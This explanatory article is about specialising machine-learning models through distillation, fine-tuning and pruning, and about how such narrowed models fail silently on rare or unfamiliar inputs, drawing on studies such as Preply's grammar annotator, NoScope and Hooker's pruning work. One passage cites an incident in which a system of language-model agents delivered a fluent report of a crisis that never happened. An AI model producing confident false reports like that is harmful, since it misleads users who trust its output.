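# Reliability of Models Specialised to Their Common Inputs, and Their Silent Failures on Rare Ones

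## Narrowing a model, rare inputs and silent failure

Narrowing a machine-learning model means specialising it to the kinds of input it receives most often. Developers do this by training a small model to copy a large one on those inputs, or by training an existing model further on them. The narrowed model usually costs less to run, and it is often more accurate on common inputs than the general model it replaces. But a good average score is weak evidence of how it behaves on inputs that seldom or never appeared in that training.

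Preply, an online language-tutoring company, made such a replacement. Its software reads transcripts of English lessons, tags what the learner said with grammar concepts from a list of 34, marks the exact words and judges whether the learner used the concept correctly. A pilot version used GPT-5.4, a large general model from OpenAI, and every request included 3,810 tokens (word fragments) of instructions. Extending that to all learners would have exceeded the budget. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes how Preply replaced GPT-5.4 with a 0.8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5.4's annotations, at about a sixteenth of the cost. On 689 utterances that mirror ordinary traffic, the small model recovered 85% of the annotations that human markers had settled on, with concept, wording and verdict all correct, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

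Those figures are for a model whose training data the team had reviewed and rebalanced. As a control, they also trained the same small model on the raw pilot annotations, in which some concepts hardly occur, such as the present perfect continuous, with 187 examples in 83,815 training utterances. On a second, harder benchmark, this control recovered 41% of all annotations, but only 21% on average for the nine rarest concepts. After GPT-5.4 re-checked the labels and the team added 90,000 synthetic examples, some weighted towards rare concepts, the figures rose to 81% and 67%. The raw labels were also noisy, so scarcity does not fully explain the 21%, and the experiment did not separate the two causes. The benchmark also has only 171 instances of the nine concepts combined. Still, the rare concepts did far worse than the rest both before and after these changes.

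Preply's service sends work back to GPT-5.4 when the small model's output fails a validation check or the service breaks down. A correctly formatted reply that overlooks a use of the past perfect would pass that check.

### Terms

In distillation, a developer picks a set of inputs, runs a large model (the teacher) on them and trains a second model (the student) to reproduce the teacher's outputs. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. In that paper's version, the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities, and training reduces the distillation loss, a measure of the difference between the two models' lists. Even the ratios between very small probabilities carry information about how the teacher generalises. For example, a teacher may give a photograph of a BMW almost no chance of showing a garbage truck,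 but a far smaller chance of showing a carrot.

Narrow fine-tuning takes a model that already has broad training and continues training it on data from one domain or task. Dey and Kumar (2026) compare this with distillation in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*. Fine-tuning leaves the model's design and running costs roughly unchanged, while a distilled student model can have any design. Their student had 8,546 parameters, and its teacher had 53.2 million. The two methods can also be combined, as when Preply fine-tuned an existing small model on a larger model's answers.

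The idea predates its name. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, compressed ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers into smaller, faster models, with devices such as hearing aids in mind. Concern about further training is older. At the end of the 1980s, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that add one to a digit, and then the 17 that add two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, and to zero by the fifteenth. Researchers have since called this effect catastrophic forgetting.

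The deployment distribution is the range of inputs a system receives in use and how often each occurs. Common inputs are the kinds that make up most of this distribution and most of the narrowing data. A narrowed model can follow the deployment distribution closely. In *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, for example, Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026) replaced a GPT-4 system, which turned plain-English requests into automated office workflows, with a fine-tuned model of 7 billion parameters. They sampled most of their 68,000 training examples according to how often customers used each operation, and their 1,000 test examples followed the same pattern. Such a test measures in-domain accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the narrowing data.

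Some narrowed models are controllers, or policies, which map what a machine or software agent observes to its next action, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the angle of a steering wheel, or the next command in a terminal.

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate, for example if it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% is more accurate but worse calibrated.

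A silent failure is a wrong output that arrives with no error message, low confidence, refusal or alarm. The workflow system of Nair and colleagues can fail loudly or silently. If the model writes code that the compiler cannot parse, the customer receives no workflow and knows that something went wrong. If it writes valid actions in the wrong order, the code compiles, and the similarity score that the team used to grade outputs may not reflect the error either. Silent failures are not limited to narrowed models. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of incidents in a working system of language-model agents. In its worst case, every component worked, yet the system produced a fluent report of a crisis that never happened and delivered it on time to "a user who has every reason to believe it". Narrowing may add a region of inputs where such failures cluster.

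### Scarce in training, or absent from it

Rare inputs occur in deployment but are scarce in the narrowing data or missing from it altogether. Scarcity and absence cause different trouble.

When examples of an input are scarce, training still pushes the model towards the right answer, but only weakly, because it minimises average error and so weights each kind of input by its frequency. A developer who knows about a rare kind of input, such as the past perfect, can count its examples, measure the model's error on them and add more examples. Preply did roughly this. The difficulty is finding the money and attention to do it.

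An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when the data used to train or narrow the model contained nothing of its kind. Developers have no held-out examples of such inputs on which to measure the model's error, and they cannot add data for a category they have not thought of. An ordinary classifier still gives an answer, because it has to divide its probability among the labels it has. Detection methods therefore compute a separate OOD score for each input and treat the input as unfamiliar when the score crosses a threshold.

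An input that is missing from the narrowing data may have been common in a fine-tuned model's earlier, broad training. The model could handle that input before fine-tuning, and whether it still can depends on how much the fine-tuning overwrote. A student model that started from random weights has only what it learned from the teacher's outputs.

A distilled model can learn to recognise inputs that were missing from its distillation data. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that reads handwritten digits. With all ten digits in the distillation data, the student made 74 errors on the test set. They then removed every 3 from that data and distilled a new student. It made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it read almost 87% of the threes correctly without having seen one in training. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for the class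 "3", a number that shifts how readily it gives that answer, was far too low. Raising the bias reduced the errors on threes to 14. The teacher's probabilities on images of other digits had apparently contained enough information about what a 3 looks like.

The harsher version of the experiment trained the student only on 7s and 8s. That student got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction.

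The student already had much of the ability it seemed to lack, and a small adjustment was enough to reveal it. But the researchers chose the size of that adjustment using test data that included the missing digits. A developer who does not know which kind of input is missing cannot do this, so the 133 errors would remain.

### How the average can improve while rare errors multiply

The general rule for adding up errors is simple. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs, in which each input counts as 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, multiplied by the probability that the input occurs. Sorting the inputs into two groups, with r as the share of rare ones, turns the sum into:

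total error = (1 − r) × error on common inputs + r × error on rare inputs

Suppose that one input in a hundred is rare. The error rates below are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| r = 1% (illustrative) | Error on common inputs | Error on rare inputs | Total error | Errors per 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 4% | 10% | 4.06% | 3,960 common + 100 rare |
| Narrowed model | 2% | 60% | 2.58% | 1,980 common + 600 rare |

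The narrowed model makes over a third fewer errors in total but fails six times as often on rare inputs. Anyone who compares the two models by total error will pick the narrowed one, which is the right choice if all errors are equally serious.

Rare and common errors often do different amounts of harm. If a rare error does c times as much harm as a common one, then per 100,000 inputs the general model's errors do 3,960 + 100c units of harm and the narrowed model's do 1,980 + 600c, where one unit is the harm from a common error. The two totals are equal at c = 3.96, so narrowing reduces total harm only when a rare error is less than about four times as harmful as a common one. This is probably no obstacle for a grammar tutor, since a missed past perfect hurts a learner about as much as a missed article. For a car, the multiple could easily be in the hundreds if the common error is a slightly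 late lane change and the rare one is a failure to brake for somebody lying in the road.

The result is just as sensitive to r. If only one input in a thousand is rare, the break-even multiple rises to about 40. If just under 4% are rare, the narrowed model loses its advantage even when all errors are equally serious. And r can change after deployment, because customers change their habits or a product enters a new country. A controller's own mistakes can also change r, since they may carry it into situations missing from its training data.

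An overall calibration check can also miss failures on rare inputs. The narrowed model in the table is right about 97.4% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 97%, it would be almost perfectly calibrated overall, yet it is right on only 40% of rare inputs.

The formula leaves out whether anybody notices an error, which directly affects c. If a system can tell that an input is unusual, it can pass the input to a larger model or a person (deferral), and the failure then causes only a delay. If the error is silent, nobody steps in to reduce the harm it does.

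### Two expectations about narrowing

One reason to narrow a general model is that most jobs use only a small part of what it can do. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, summarises 2025 work by Belcak and colleagues on software agents, which typically make short calls in a fixed format. Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could serve 40–70% of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks, but this estimate does not include results from actually replacing those calls. Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl (2025) report a small test of such a replacement in *Poodle*. Their prototype monitors requests to a large model, identifies a recurring task, trains a cheap substitute on the large model's answers and switches to it. On film reviews, a small language model trained on 5,000 machine-labelled examples judged the sentiment correctly 90% of the time, against nearly 94% for the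 large model. They conclude that small specialised models can compete on well-scoped tasks.

A narrow task is also easier to test. Preply could list its 34 concepts and check each one, whereas nobody can list everything users might ask of GPT-5.4. The general model is not necessarily reliable where the narrowed one fails. On Preply's ordinary traffic, GPT-5.4 missed more than a third of the annotations even with long instructions.

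The opposite expectation is that a narrowed model has lost abilities that unusual cases require, and that the usual tests cannot detect the loss. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, gives the most general version of this argument. Training makes the student match the teacher only on the inputs in the distillation set, and only in the outputs the developer compares. It constrains the rest of the student's behaviour weakly or not at all. A student can therefore equal the teacher's benchmark score and still differ in calibration, in how it handles minority cases or in how readily it declines a question. The argument seems sound, but it establishes only that such losses are possible. Their size has to be measured, and Wang grants that some of them are acceptable.

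Across six datasets, Dey and Kumar's tiny student model kept between 95% and 100.5% of its teacher's accuracy. But they found that overall accuracy can hide differences in error rates between racial groups, and that compression widened those differences. Even Nair and colleagues, whose replacement succeeded, warn that small models retain less knowledge and can be brittle.

The formula resolves much of this disagreement. The hopeful argument is mostly about error on common inputs and the sceptical one is mostly about error on rare inputs, so both can be right about the same model. It is still disputed whether a "well-scoped" task really keeps r small, how much worse the narrowed model is than the general one on inputs outside that scope, and whether anyone would find out. On the last point, Strassenburg and colleagues name a shift in the distribution of inputs as an open challenge, suggest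 sending a fraction of requests to both models for comparison, and leave continuous monitoring to future work. If that fraction were one in a hundred, then with the illustrative figures above, 100,000 requests would yield 1,000 comparisons, and about ten of those would involve a rare input.

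## What a narrowed model gains on common inputs

Narrowing can reduce error on common inputs for two reasons, the first of which is capacity. A network has a fixed number of parameters, which a general model has to use for every distinction that its training rewarded. An object detector that knows thousands of classes must tell sheep from apples at any angle. A model that only decides whether a bus is in view needs far fewer distinctions, so even a small network may have room to make them well. *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) hypothesises that language models above about 100 billion parameters have enough capacity to spread over many tasks, while models below 10 billion do not, but can become decent at one task if they concentrate their capacity on it.

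The other reason is that a deployment setting often has regularities that do not hold elsewhere. Buses on one street pass a fixed camera at much the same angle all day, against the same background. Unlike a general model, a narrowed model can rely on these regularities, but its accuracy then depends on the setting staying the same.

### One camera and one kind of object

NoScope, a video-analysis system from Stanford, used both. When Kang, Emmons and colleagues (2017), in *NoScope*, described it, accurate object detectors ran at 30 to 80 frames per second on a graphics card that cost about $4,000, which made thousands of hours of footage too expensive to search. A NoScope user picks a video and a type of object, such as buses in a Taipei webcam feed, and the system reports when that object is in view. It works as follows:

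1. A large general detector, YOLOv2, labels a stretch of footage from the camera.
2. The system trains small networks to reproduce those labels, trying 24 designs with two or four convolutional layers. Each network outputs its confidence that the object is present.
3. A difference detector compares new frames with a picture of the empty scene, or with a frame from shortly before. If little has changed, the system reuses the label it already has.
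4. If the frame has changed, the small network examines it. Confidence below a lower threshold means "no bus" and confidence above an upper threshold means "bus". Between the two, YOLOv2 examines the frame.
5. An optimiser searches for the fastest combination of detector, network and thresholds that keeps false positives and false negatives within limits set by the user, by default 1% each.

The optimiser estimates the average time per frame as:

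time = s × T(difference) + s × m × T(small) + s × m × u × T(large)

Here s is the share of frames the system checks, m is the share of those that have changed, and u is the share of changed frames for which the small network's output is uncertain. Each T is the time one component needs for one frame. YOLOv2 needs 12.5 milliseconds, and at the best speeds in the paper the small network needs about 0.037 and the difference detector 0.01. Suppose the system checks every fifteenth frame, half of those have changed, and the small network's output is uncertain for a tenth of the changed ones. The average time per frame is then about 0.044 milliseconds, almost 290 times faster than running YOLOv2 on everything. YOLOv2 still accounts for about 96% of that time, so the optimiser saves the most time by making u small, which means accepting the small network's output as often as the training footage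 allows.

On seven webcam videos, NoScope processed frames 40 to 5,400 times faster than YOLOv2 while keeping 99% of its accuracy, and 100 to 10,000 times faster while keeping at least 90%. Kang and colleagues also trained networks of the same size as NoScope's specialised ones, for the same yes-or-no task, but on a general collection of photographs. NoScope ran slower with these networks on every video, by a factor of up to 20. Since size and task were the same, the advantage came from training on the particular scene.

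"Accuracy" here means agreement with YOLOv2, so the small network counts as correct when it repeats the large one's mistakes. The test footage came from the same camera as the training footage, and for five of the videos it was recorded the following day. Kang and colleagues say that the error limits hold only as far as the training footage resembles later footage, and that someone must rerun the whole procedure if the scene changes dramatically.

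Suppose the wind turns the camera by twenty degrees. If the difference detector compares frames with the old picture of the empty street, every frame now looks changed, and it passes them all on. This takes extra time but causes no errors. The small network is more dangerous because it was not trained on this view but still outputs a confidence, which the system compares with thresholds set for the old view. If the confidence falls outside the uncertain band, the system can report "no bus" without running YOLOv2, which could have handled the new angle. The paper did not test this case, since all its cameras were fixed, but nothing in the design prevents this failure.

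### Does the gain require a loss elsewhere?

Fu and colleagues tested their capacity hypothesis on arithmetic word problems. They asked a GPT-3.5 model for 40 worked solutions to each of about 7,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They trained Flan-T5 models with 250 million to 11 billion parameters on the resulting 130,000 examples. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 13.5% to 22.4%, and it also improved on three other sets of word problems that it had not trained on.

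Specialisation reduced the same model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 35.8% to zero when it wrote out its steps, and from 39.9% to 3.2% when it answered directly. The 11-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern and even lost 4.1 points on one of the other sets of word problems. Fu and colleagues describe this as trading general abilities for a special one.

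Their results fit that description, but they do not show that the trade was necessary. The models lost step-by-step reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard as soon as training began, while their arithmetic improved gradually. If arithmetic had been displacing other skills because the models lacked capacity for both, the two should have changed at a more similar pace. The sudden drop looks more like a change in how the models respond to a question. The models are also old, and a more recent experiment separates the gain from the loss more clearly.

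In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, into a specialist using questions and answers without worked reasoning. The specialist then wrote its own reasoning for the training questions. The researchers filtered out poor examples and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the rest. They did this for chemistry, physics and translation between English and eight languages with little training data.

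The researchers tested each model at three distances from its training. In-task tests used the same kind of problem as the training data. In-domain tests used a different kind of problem from the same field, such as general chemistry instead of molecule questions, or reasoning instead of translation in the same eight languages. Out-of-domain tests covered general reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also compared three ways of training the specialist, which were updating all its parameters (full fine-tuning), training small add-on matrices (LoRA), and updating only selected layers. The table compares the students of the layer-selective specialists with the fully fine-tuned specialists.

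| Test | Original 8B model | General 32B model | Student (layer-selective specialist) | Specialist (full fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, in-task | 19.34 | 25.35 | 29.54 | 59.65 |
| Chemistry, in-domain | 60.19 | 68.09 | 60.47 | 57.72 |
| Chemistry, out-of-domain | 42.22 | 51.23 | 42.11 | 33.60 |
| Physics, in-task | 90.21 | 92.45 | 92.75 | 90.73 |
| Physics, in-domain | 68.61 | 77.86 | 70.84 | 68.43 |
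| Physics, out-of-domain | 42.22 | 51.23 | 40.80 | 16.31 |
| Translation, in-task | 29.48 | 33.78 | 34.17 | 35.93 |
| Translation, in-domain | 44.99 | 49.13 | 43.87 | 23.86 |
| Translation, out-of-domain | 42.22 | 51.23 | 41.23 | 6.90 |

The results for the student models in the fourth column are good evidence for narrowing. On their own task, the students beat a general 32-billion-parameter model four times their size, though only narrowly in physics and translation. Out of domain, they scored 0.1 to 1.4 points below the original model. But on other in-domain tests, the larger model led by 5 to 8 points in all three fields.

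Full fine-tuning produced the largest gain in the table, 40 points on the chemistry task, but lost almost 9 points out of domain. In physics it gained half a point and lost 26 out of domain. The layer-selective student gained more there and lost less, so the gain did not require such a large loss. Part of the damage was to the model's reasoning. In a sample of the chemistry specialists' output, only 8.9% of the fully fine-tuned model's responses contained a properly formed reasoning section, against 92.5% for the layer-selective one.

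The study compares specialists with their students in 27 cases, covering three fields, three training methods and three distances. The student won 12 of them (three in-task, five in-domain and four out-of-domain). Some of these wins mean little. In translation, for example, the student of the fully fine-tuned specialist scored 15.08 out of domain against its teacher's 6.90, but the original model scored 42.22. Across the 27 comparisons, a specialist's score strongly predicted its student's rank (rank correlation 0.96). A student of a badly narrowed teacher therefore tends to inherit the teacher's weaknesses, even though it starts from an undamaged copy of the original model.

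Tu and colleagues also adjusted the trade-off directly by adding a penalty for outputs that differed from the original model's. Raising the penalty tenfold reduced the chemistry specialist's in-task score from 39.43 to 22.42 and raised its out-of-domain score from 29.97 to 36.10. Some trade-off therefore exists, but how much of one score is lost for a gain in the other depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

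### A gain in consistency that stays local

Accuracy is only one part of reliability. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting that always picks the highest-scoring token. Servers process prompts in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The rounding errors then differ slightly, which can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tried to train this fragility away. They call a step fragile if the gap between the top two scores is smaller than the 99.9th percentile of the disturbance they measured from batching. Their training loss adds a penalty for small gaps:

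loss = ordinary loss + λ × max(0, m − gap)

The margin m is twice that percentile because the top score may fall while the second rises. The penalty has weight λ and is zero once the gap exceeds m.

Training on Wikipedia text cut the share of fragile steps by 13% on similar text, but by only 5% on mathematics problems and 3% on code. In a separate run on GSM8K, 53.8% of answers changed with batch size after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 38.1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. On code, slightly more answers changed with the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced token reversals by 22% on in-domain text, so narrowing brings some of this consistency even without the penalty.

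Answers can become more consistent without becoming more correct. The penalty widens the gap between the top two tokens whether or not the top one is right, and on GSM8K it reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, depending on the margin. All the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the size of these effects in larger models is unknown.

### When the training data is too narrow

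Training a small model only on the task it will perform can fail, even though the capacity argument might suggest doing so. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to read a string of bits and tell whether the number of 1s at certain positions was odd or even. In the hard version, 16 positions mattered. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard version learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included four easier versions, each with four of those positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. The networks probably computed the answers to the four easier versions first and then combined them.

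Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and note that driverless cars do not need to train on a library of text. But if other skills build on each other in this way, a developer does better to narrow a broadly trained model than to start from scratch. Fu and colleagues did this with Flan-T5, and Tu and colleagues did it with Qwen3-8B.

Michaud and colleagues also found that pruning, which deletes parts of a large network and retrains the rest, needed less data than distillation into a new network to reach the same performance, both for recognising even digits and for predicting Python code. In the Python experiment, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, once the network had been retrained. Skills do not appear to occupy separate parts of the network, so a developer cannot simply remove the unneeded ones without affecting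 the rest. The researchers did not test these models outside their narrow tasks, so the comparison shows only which method is better on common inputs.

### Small specialised models in software agents

Researchers now argue most strongly for narrowing the models used in software agents. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, point out that an agent's instructions already restrict a general model to a small part of its abilities. They argue that a small model trained on only the format the surrounding code requires is less likely to slip into another. They say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and that developers can fine-tune the smaller model overnight. Their recipe resembles the prototype of Strassenburg and colleagues, with the agent's own logs as training data.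 Developers would remove private information from the logs, fine-tune a small model for each group of similar requests on about 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and repeat the process as usage changes.

Belcak and colleagues give two replies to the main objection to small specialised models, which is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better and should therefore do better on any language task, however narrow. The first is that the scaling studies behind this objection do not account for fine-tuning the small model on the task. This is convincing for common inputs, and Tu and colleagues' in-task results support it. The second is that agents break complex problems into steps so simple that broad understanding hardly matters. This assumes that the agent breaks the problem down well. It may not do so on an unusual request, and the small model then receives a step that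 is not simple.

The paper's own case studies have the same weakness. Its highest estimate of replaceable calls is 70%, for Cradle, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Those calls cover repetitive workflows and click sequences learned in advance, while the larger model still handles changing interfaces and unexpected errors. Belcak and colleagues also concede that the savings depend on the case, because a specialised model may sit idle when a shared general model would be in use.

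Later work on agents supports part of their argument. *AgenticQwen* (2026) presents small models trained for industrial tool use, including one in a working data-analysis system. It reports strong results with far fewer parameters, but finds that open-ended tasks and very long inputs remain hard for these models. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) notes that small models degrade more than the largest ones as their input grows. An agent's input grows with every step, so a model that is reliable on single calls may be less reliable late in a long job.

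Belcak and colleagues count formatting as an advantage of small models, but it is also a common weakness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) identifies badly formatted tool calls as the dominant failure when small models run agents. Fine-tuning on one format should help, and so does constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. Neither ensures that the content of a well-formed call is right. Agents may also need models above a minimum size. *APTBench* (2025), which tests models before any fine-tuning for conversation, found that the smallest ones did not acquire the abilities agents need, though among models of similar size the training data seemed to matter most.

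Supporters of small models usually keep a large one for harder cases. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for complex reasoning, long documents and safety-critical judgement. This arrangement keeps the savings on common calls, but it works only if the system can recognise a hard case before the small model answers it wrongly.

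## What distilled and compressed models lose

During distillation, a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A network first gives every possible answer a score z, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how evenly it spreads them:

probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all answers j)

Suppose a teacher scores a photograph 8 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so the student learns little beyond the top answer. At T = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the greater likeness of a car to a truck than to a carrot now has a real effect on training. For n distillation inputs, the loss is:

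loss = −(T² / n) × sum over inputs and answers of [teacher's probability × log(student's probability)]

*A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) gives this formula for the loss in Compressor, a method for shrinking models that analyse program code. The loss is lowest when the teacher's and student's probabilities match on every input. The factor T² offsets the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Many papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which differs only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so minimising either gives the same student.

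The 1/n makes the loss an average over the inputs the developer chose, so each kind of input counts in proportion to its share of the distillation set. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are of a rare kind, reducing the mismatch on each of those by one unit lowers the loss about as much as reducing it by a thousandth of a unit on each of the others. Training will fix the rare kind only if doing so barely increases the mismatch on other inputs, or if the same change helps elsewhere.

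A kind of input that is absent from the set has a weight of zero, so the student could give any answer to it without changing the loss. It may still answer correctly, as Hinton and colleagues' student did with the unseen threes. But that success depended on how much threes have in common with the other digits, and the loss would not have corrected a failure.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

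Wang uses the term "retention assumption" for the belief that equal test scores mean equal ability. To measure the differences that test scores miss, Wang defines a separate loss for each ability that matters in use. This loss is the average difference between teacher and student in that ability, over the inputs where it matters. It can be large even when the distillation loss and the difference in test scores are both close to zero.

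Three of the losses Wang lists concern rare inputs: poorer handling of minority cases, a weaker sense of when not to answer, and lower reliability on unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs. The evidence on minority cases is weaker than the evidence on unfamiliar and altered inputs, because it comes largely from work on models that train on generated data over repeated rounds, where losses can build up. Ordinary distillation involves only one round. A student with the same score as its teacher could also handle some rare inputs better than the teacher does. Wang proposes that developers publish a statement of which abilities they checked, what the student lost and why they accept the loss.

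As an example of what such checks can find, Wang cites Awal and colleagues, who tested small student models of two code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The tasks were to recognise when two pieces of code do the same thing and to predict security vulnerabilities. Compression in this field can be extreme. Compressor, for example, reduces CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3.

Awal and colleagues report two main figures, which Wang's summary conflates. The first comes from a test in which they gave variables and functions new names likely to mislead the model, without changing the program's behaviour. Students that had performed about as well as their teachers on the original code lost up to 285% more performance than the teachers on the renamed code. For example, if a teacher's score fell by 2 percentage points, a drop 285% larger would be 7.7 points.

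The second figure, discrepancies of up to 62%, came from comparing the teacher's and student's outputs on the same unaltered code. It therefore does not test Wang's claim that the students fail under transformations that preserve behaviour. The comparisons covered the chosen labels, the full lists of probabilities and calibration, so 62% does not mean that the student gave a different answer to 62% of inputs. A discrepancy also does not show which model was right.

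The renaming result is more relevant to rare inputs because it shows that a student can rely more heavily than its teacher on surface features that are reliable in ordinary code. But the renaming was adversarial, so it is only weak evidence of how often ordinary programmers would choose names that cause the same failure.

### Why rare subtypes need room

A small student might lose rare cases even if its distillation data contained them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason. He treats each class as a mixture of subtypes. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subtypes are common and a long tail are rare, so many subtypes will appear exactly once in a training set.

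Some of these single examples are worth learning. If a subtype makes up about one in n inputs, learning its label improves accuracy on future inputs of that subtype. Others come from subtypes so rare that they will hardly ever recur. One example is not enough for the learner to distinguish the two cases, so it must learn both to get close to the lowest possible error.

Feldman calls this memorisation and defines it as a difference between two probabilities:

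memorisation = P(model is right on the example after training with it) − P(model is right on it after training without it)

The value is high when the model gets the example right but could not have worked it out from the rest of the data. Feldman then proves a lower bound on the error of any learning method. In the simplest case, where every label is correct, it is:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples the model gets wrong

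Here τ is the average true frequency of the subtypes that appear exactly once in the training data. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common subtype is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and the error of a method that does not memorise is about 7 percentage points higher.

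Compression limits memorisation because storing an exceptional label uses capacity and corrects only one training example. The same capacity could correct thousands of examples if it encoded a feature of a common subtype. A model with little capacity therefore does best on average by not memorising the exceptions.

Such a limit reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman considers models for which memorisation, as defined above, cannot exceed one half. With 5,000 subtypes, this limit adds 1.5 percentage points of error when there are 50,000 examples and 3.5 points when there are only 10,000. If the training data combines these two groups, the smaller one loses more than twice as much accuracy. A group can also lose more because it is more varied. With 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subtypes, the limit adds 3.1 points. A developer who only counts the examples in each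 class would miss the effect of variety, because a large class can still consist mostly of subtypes that appear once.

These calculations assume that the label of one subtype reveals nothing about the label of another. Real subtypes often share features, and a teacher's probabilities can carry information about them, as with the unseen threes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. But the loss may also extend beyond the rare examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features.

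A distilled language model can predict text about as well as its teacher but be less truthful or make worse ethical judgements. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, attribute this loss to both missing data and missing capacity. They adjusted the weights of students with 120 to 760 million parameters towards preferred answers, while penalising changes to the students' output on other text. This improved their measure of ethical judgement by 5.3% to 8.6% and of truthfulness by 1.6% to 4.8%, while worsening the students' text prediction by at most 1.6%. Since the students could improve this much without growing, a lack of capacity cannot fully explain the loss. The gains are small, though, and they measure a preference between two supplied answers, which is an easier test than writing a truthful answer unaided.

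### What pruning removes

Much of the direct evidence that compression harms rare cases comes from pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero instead of training a separate student. A pruning experiment can keep the training data fixed and vary only the number of remaining weights, so it tests the capacity argument more cleanly than distillation, where the choice of inputs also matters.

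In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the individual images that pruning affects. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, because one full network and one pruned network could disagree on an image simply because they started from different random weights. They counted a test image as affected if the label that the 30 full networks chose most often differed from the label that the 30 pruned networks chose most often. This method does not need the correct label, so a developer could also use it on unlabelled images from a system in use.

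The table gives their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. The last row shows quantisation, which keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Affected classes | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
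| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 70% pruning, overall accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but accuracy on more than a third of the classes changed by significantly more or less than that. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to blurred, noisy and foggy versions of the test images, and this sensitivity increased with pruning.

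The smaller counts in the table are less informative. Hooker and colleagues tested each class at the 5% significance level, at which chance alone would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes, so 68 is hardly more than noise. Storing weights in 16 bits affected 2,019 images, even though accuracy was almost unchanged at 76.65%. The networks had probably been almost evenly split on many of these images. The increase from 2,019 to 5,136 images is better evidence that pruning itself changes the model's behaviour.

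It is also unclear whether the affected images are rare or just difficult. The full networks classified only about 40% of them correctly. Human reviewers judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 44% required distinguishing between very similar classes, also compared with 9%. ImageNet has roughly the same number of training images in each class, so it is better suited to finding difficult images than to testing the effect of class frequency.

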